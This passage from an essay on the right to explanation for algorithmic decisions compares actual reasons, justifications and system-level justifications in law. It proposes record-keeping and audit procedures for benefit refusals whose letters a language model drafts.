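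| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit and similar decisions | It names the principal reasons, taken from factors the lender actually used | How or why each factor counted |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Results of AI systems that affect people | It gives the main criteria and principles behind the result | Whatever can't technically or reasonably be explained |
| Public bodies' duty in England and the US | Varies with the statute and the kind of decision | It gives the grounds on which the body decided at the time | Most of the evidence and the officials' private deliberations |

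The last entry in the table explains why cases like the census one are rare. American courts normally don't examine an official's thinking, and someone who suspects a false reason needs strong evidence of bad faith before a judge will investigate. That restraint protects officials from having to testify about every decision. It makes less sense for a model, because an expert can test the model by rerunning the applicant's file with small changes.

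The applicant would need access to the model for that, and a public body may not have access itself. Houston's school district scored its teachers with software from a private company that kept the method secret. Neither the district nor the teachers whose jobs were at risk could recalculate the scores. In 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial because the secrecy might have denied them the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires. The district settled the case and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

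## If the actual reasons cannot be had, would a justification do?

The teachers in Houston wanted to know how the software had calculated their scores. They could also have asked whether such scores were good grounds for dismissing anyone. Babic and colleagues think the second question matters more, and that people in this position need a right to a justification rather than an explanation. A justification gives normative reasons for a decision and doesn't claim to report how the model reached it. If a model is reliable and justifiable, they argue, people can trust it even when nobody can explain it.

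They compare such a model to paracetamol. Doctors have used it for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, and patients trust it because of the trials and regulators behind it. The comparison is less reassuring when a model refuses applicants, because someone wrongly refused may never find out, whereas a patient whose headache persists can tell that the drug hasn't worked.

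To show what a justification involves, Babic and colleagues imagine a model that ranks 100 people who need a kidney and puts Tom 57th. The first fifty are White patients aged 51 to 60, all in poor health. The other fifty, including Tom, are Black patients aged 21 to 30, all in good health. Justifying his place would mean weighing how much he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many good years it would give him. It might also involve principles that hold whatever the consequences, such as that race must never count. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this ranking, and they can make that judgment without looking inside the model.

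But they add that a coin flip could have produced the same list, and that someone might then defend it as fair. So whether Tom has a complaint can depend on how the list was made. The principle about race raises the same difficulty, since nobody can tell from good reasons for a ranking whether race affected it.

Their legal analogy has a similar gap. An American appeals court reviews a trial judge's stated reasons for legal errors. It doesn't ask whether she secretly favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor. In a footnote, Babic and colleagues allow an exception for evidence that she took a bribe. A bribed judge can write a flawless opinion, so the court can ignore her motives only while it has no reason to suspect a disqualifying one. We should give a model that learned from past decisions less benefit of the doubt. Anyone who justifies its decisions needs evidence that no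 forbidden factor determined them. Rerunning the model with only the suspect factor changed can often provide that evidence, which is much less than a full account of the model's reasons.

Lawyers had a version of this idea long before machine learning. On the traditional view, the law requires officials to give reasons because nobody can observe their deliberation, and they may be unable or unwilling to report it accurately. The reasons let a reviewer check whether a decision fits the rules, whatever the official was thinking. In an office with hundreds of caseworkers, written reasons also help supervisors notice when two caseworkers interpret the same rule differently.

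### Justifying the whole system to the public

A government that uses one model for thousands of decisions could justify the model's design instead of each result. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, lists five things that it might justify:

1. The decision in one person's case.
2. The rule or algorithm that produced it.
3. The choice of what the system should optimise.
4. How, and how well, developers trained it to do that.
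5. Its effects on different groups of people.

Existing explanation methods deal with the first two. Pamuk wants officials to focus on the other three and to defend their choices to the public in terms of values the public can dispute. She calls this a system-level justification.

Pamuk distrusts individual explanations partly because of the power they can give the state. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to score the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Pamuk imagines officials using such a model to tell parents what they must do to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. The county has published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the model is biased. According to Pamuk, officials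 have never publicly defended the trade-offs in its design.

Her most successful example comes from the United Kingdom, where the pandemic stopped students from taking their A-levels, the exams at the end of school. The government used an algorithm to predict their grades from each school's past results, teachers' rankings of their students and earlier exam results. Almost 40% of the grades were lower than students had expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest drops. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the spread of grades close to earlier years. People could connect this aim with the pattern of results, and they protested. The head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned, although Pamuk says the algorithm had broken no law.

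But this wasn't a machine-learning model, and its few inputs were easy to understand. People could learn roughly how it worked as well as what it was for, so the case doesn't show that a justification alone would have been enough.

Officials can also misstate why they built a system, just as the US commerce secretary misstated the reason for his census question. A false reason for a system may be easier to expose than a false reason for one refusal, because developers have to specify what a model should predict. Suppose a minister claims that a benefits model identifies people who aren't looking for work. If its developers trained it to predict whom caseworkers had refused, anyone with access to the training records can show that the claim is false.

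### Explanation as conversation

Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, defends on different grounds explanations that don't reveal the process. She treats an explanation as further communication. When someone doesn't understand what we did, we put it another way, and they never gain access to our thoughts, let alone our neurons. Esposito takes this from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that people never transfer thoughts to each other and that each listener builds their own understanding from what the speaker offers.

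On this account, an explanation succeeds if the other person understands enough to "respond, object, elaborate". A separate program could explain an opaque model in this way by answering each person's questions in terms that suit them. Developers wouldn't have to make the model simpler or less accurate, because the explaining happens after the decision. Esposito accepts that the information in the answers would usually differ from what the model used.

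A conversation has an advantage over a letter, since Steve could ask what "high debt" means and whether his student loan counts. But Esposito also wants the conversation to give people some control, so that they can verify and contest what the machine did. If the answers concern something else, Steve can understand them, object to them and get a reply without learning any more about why he was refused. Esposito concludes that a successful explanation doesn't guarantee responsible use of a model's results.

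### What the individual still lacks

A system that the public accepts can still make the wrong decision about one person. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and would revoke their visas if it found any. News outlets reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. Pamuk wants the government to explain how it defined support for terrorism, whose posts developers used to train the tool, and how it weighs a wrongful revocation against a missed sympathiser. Those are good questions for the public to ask, but a student whose post the tool has misread also needs to know which post it was.

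Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, makes this objection to system-level information generally. Such information helps people protest against a system as a whole, but leaves them with little to say about a mistake in their own case. Someone may also accept every fact in his file but dispute the reasoning, which he can't do unless he knows what it was. Buijsman draws on the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who in 2022 based a right to explanation on what she called informed self-advocacy. People need to know how a system decides so that they can plan around its rules and hold someone to account when it treats them wrongly.

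A justification may serve neither purpose, since it could lead Steve to pay off debts that had no effect on his score.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, object on grounds of respect. They imagine an administrator who refuses a man a benefit. When he asks why, she tells him who appointed her, under which laws, and what she does to avoid bias. All of it may be true, but she hasn't treated him as someone who can understand and assess the grounds for using the state's power against him. They think an agency does much the same if it describes how developers built and trained a model but can't explain its output in his case. Pamuk's justifications would give him more, because they include the values behind the design, but they still wouldn't tell him why he in particular was refused.

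Sarid and Ben-Zvi also respond to the claim that officials' minds are just as opaque as models. They grant, for the sake of argument, that nobody can trace a decision through an official's brain. But the law requires only the official's motivating reasons, the considerations in light of which she acted. Their example is a lactose-intolerant woman who turns down a piece of cake because she wrongly believes it contains milk. Nobody needs to study her brain to understand why she refused. Now suppose a friend tells her that the cake has no milk in it. If she takes a piece, milk was probably her reason. If she instead says that she isn't hungry, and then that she dislikes chocolate, her friend will start to suspect that milk was never her reason.

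Both camps therefore agree that people don't need an account of the machinery. They disagree about whether the stated consideration has to be the one that decided the matter.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that using an opaque model has a drawback, but they don't want to ban such models, because speed or accuracy may sometimes outweigh it. They also worry about a loss that no single case reveals. If officials act on more and more predictions that nobody can explain, Sarid and Ben-Zvi expect people to lose some of their understanding of the world around them, including how the state treats them. The sociologist Max Weber described modern history as a process of "disenchantment", in which people gained this understanding.

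### What legal reasons are for

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four purposes of giving reasons in law:

1. Better and fairer decisions. An official who has to defend a decision tends to make it more slowly and carefully.
2. Due process. The person affected can prepare a challenge, and a reviewer has a record to examine.
3. Human agency. Reasons acknowledge that both the person affected and the person deciding can think for themselves.
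4. Authority. People accept a decision more readily when they see reasons for it.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that the explanations AI systems give to ordinary users are unfit for the first three purposes but excellent for the fourth. Having to give reasons improves decisions largely by putting pressure on a human being, who worries about her reputation or about having a ruling overturned. An explanation generated after a model's output puts no such pressure on the model. It can still make the output more acceptable, and they fear that people or machines could use it to manipulate those who receive it. They think a right to explanation could sometimes do its holders more harm than good.

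The evidence on persuasion supports them, since explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI assistant whether its answers were right or wrong. But their verdict on due process seems too sweeping, because a list of the data behind a score, with a counterfactual that someone has checked, gives a person much to challenge. The duty to explain can also put pressure on whoever chooses the model, even if it doesn't affect the model itself.

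Justifications can placate people too. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that some justifications may serve only to suppress criticism, and think a society should reconsider having them wherever it has no better use for them. Better uses, in their view, include checking the decision-maker's power and making society stop to think about its rules. They are also sceptical of letting a machine justify decisions, because the facts it learns from can't determine which values should come first.

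### An official, a model and a drafted letter

A model recommends refusing a benefit to the man from the earlier example, who sent two job applications in three months and missed an interview. An official with forty files to get through that day accepts the recommendation, then gives a language model the file, the rules and the result, and asks it to draft a letter giving the reasons. The letter states that two applications were too few, that the man missed an interview without explanation, and that together these fall short of a reasonable effort to find work.

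The letter is clear and relevant, and its facts match the file, but it is still a proxy explanation. The language model was given the result it had to support, but not how the other model had calculated the recommendation or what the official thought. She may have had no view about the interview. Her motivating reason may have been that the recommending model is usually right, which is a reason to rely on its recommendation but gives no information about him.

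On the justification view, the letter could be acceptable if its grounds are good, although Babic and colleagues would want a person to do the moral reasoning. The official's signature is little evidence that she did. Buijsman cites an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI tool. Recruiters with an 85% accurate tool did worse and spent less time on the task than those with a 75% accurate tool. An official with a good model may likewise check very little, and a well-written draft makes checking seem even less necessary.

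The drafted grounds could still become her own. If she reads the draft before she decides, checks both facts in the file, and would have approved the man if not for those facts, then she refuses him on those grounds, whoever wrote the draft. If she reads it only after deciding, she has at most found a good argument for what she had already done, though the man gets the same letter.

### When someone refutes the stated reason

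He now sends in a hospital record proving he was a patient on the day of the interview. The office can correct the file and decide again, asking whether two applications in three months were too few for a man who was ill for part of that time. Or it can keep the refusal and ask the language model for another letter that doesn't mention the interview. That letter might cite only the two applications. If he then proved that he had sent six, the next letter might cite his lack of qualifications for those jobs.

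Nobody can tell the two responses apart from the letter, because both could produce the same text. A second refusal isn't suspicious in itself, since the remaining ground may be enough, as it was for the family with too many assets and a suitable home. A ban on new grounds would sometimes force the office to pay people who don't qualify.

Babic and colleagues discuss a comparable switch. During a flu outbreak, a hospital treats the sickest patients first, then discovers that it turns away Black patients four times as often as White ones. It suddenly starts treating the poorest first instead. They think the hospital should at least disclose the change and its reason for making it, and that this reason may need a justification of its own. The benefits office could likewise have to admit that its first ground had failed and explain why it hadn't relied on the second alone. But a language model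 can write that paragraph too, so the office also needs a record from before the dispute and a procedure that doesn't start from the old result:

1. When the official decides, the office saves the file, the model's version and recommendation, and her own grounds, with the time at which she entered them. All this happens before anyone drafts a letter.
2. She notes whether each ground would be enough for a refusal by itself.
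3. If the applicant refutes a ground, the office corrects the file and reruns the same version of the model.
4. A second official decides without seeing the first result, and writes down her grounds.
5. Only then does a language model draft the letter, from the grounds that she wrote down.

The second step matters most in this man's case. If the first official noted that two applications were too few even without the missed interview, a new refusal on that ground is consistent with her original decision. If she noted that the number of applications wouldn't have justified refusal on its own, the office needs to explain what has changed. To protect herself, a busy official might mark every ground as sufficient, so somebody has to check the notes against what the office does.

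An auditor could do that with many cases at once. Suppose that in one year 200 applicants refute a ground for their refusal, and the office confirms 190 of the refusals. The auditor corrects all 200 files, removes every trace of the first decision, and mixes the files with new applications. If officials refuse about 190 again, the other grounds were sufficient. If they refuse only 120, around 70 people probably lost because the office had already refused them. Officials also disagree with each other about ordinary files, so the auditor would need to resubmit some unchallenged refusals to measure how often that happens.

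In a simpler test of the letters' value as evidence, the auditor could give the drafting model one file and ask for two letters, one refusing the benefit and one granting it. If experienced caseworkers find both equally convincing, a convincing letter is no evidence of why the office decided as it did.

### Where each view fits

A justification is enough when the rules and the facts allow only one lawful result, as when a family's assets exceed the limit for public housing. The actual reasons are similarly unnecessary when a person can verify a prediction independently. Sarid and Ben-Zvi do not object to facial recognition for being opaque, because an official can compare the face with the photograph.

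System-level justification suits choices that no individual case can settle, such as how many wrongful refusals to accept in order to prevent one wrongful payment. Babic and colleagues think it would make no sense to justify every prediction in some systems that make them very frequently, such as automated share trading. They consider justifications particularly important when a decision allocates something scarce, such as medical care. For cases between these two, they suggest that people could apply for a justification instead of receiving one automatically.

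The actual reasons matter most when a refusal depends on judgement, when the person has to plan his next steps around it, or when there is a serious risk that something forbidden influenced it. Benefit decisions about "reasonable effort" can meet all three conditions, and so can bail decisions. Sarid and Ben-Zvi add that if the law requires an official to assess how dangerous someone is, she has to show how she did so in his case, and she can't do that with a score she doesn't understand. They tentatively suggest that legislation should expressly authorise the models that produce such scores. An official could then at least show how her use of the score fits her legal duty, but the person in custody still wouldn't know what had counted against him.

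If nobody can supply the actual reasons for such a refusal, an office can stop the model from making it. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose model automatically pays claims that score high enough. Employees examine the others without help from AI, so whoever rejects a claim can explain why. In a system for diagnosing sepsis, the model suggests which tests would reduce a doctor's uncertainty, and she bases her diagnosis on the results. A benefits office could copy the insurer by letting a model approve clear cases and send the rest to employees without a recommendation.

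The model would still decide who faces closer examination. If it approved fewer people from one district than from another with similar files, more people from that district would go to a caseworker, and some would lose benefits that nobody would otherwise have questioned. Each caseworker could give her honest reasons for a refusal without knowing that the model treated the district differently. To find out, the office would have to send her a random sample of the applications the model had been ready to approve and compare how often she refused them.
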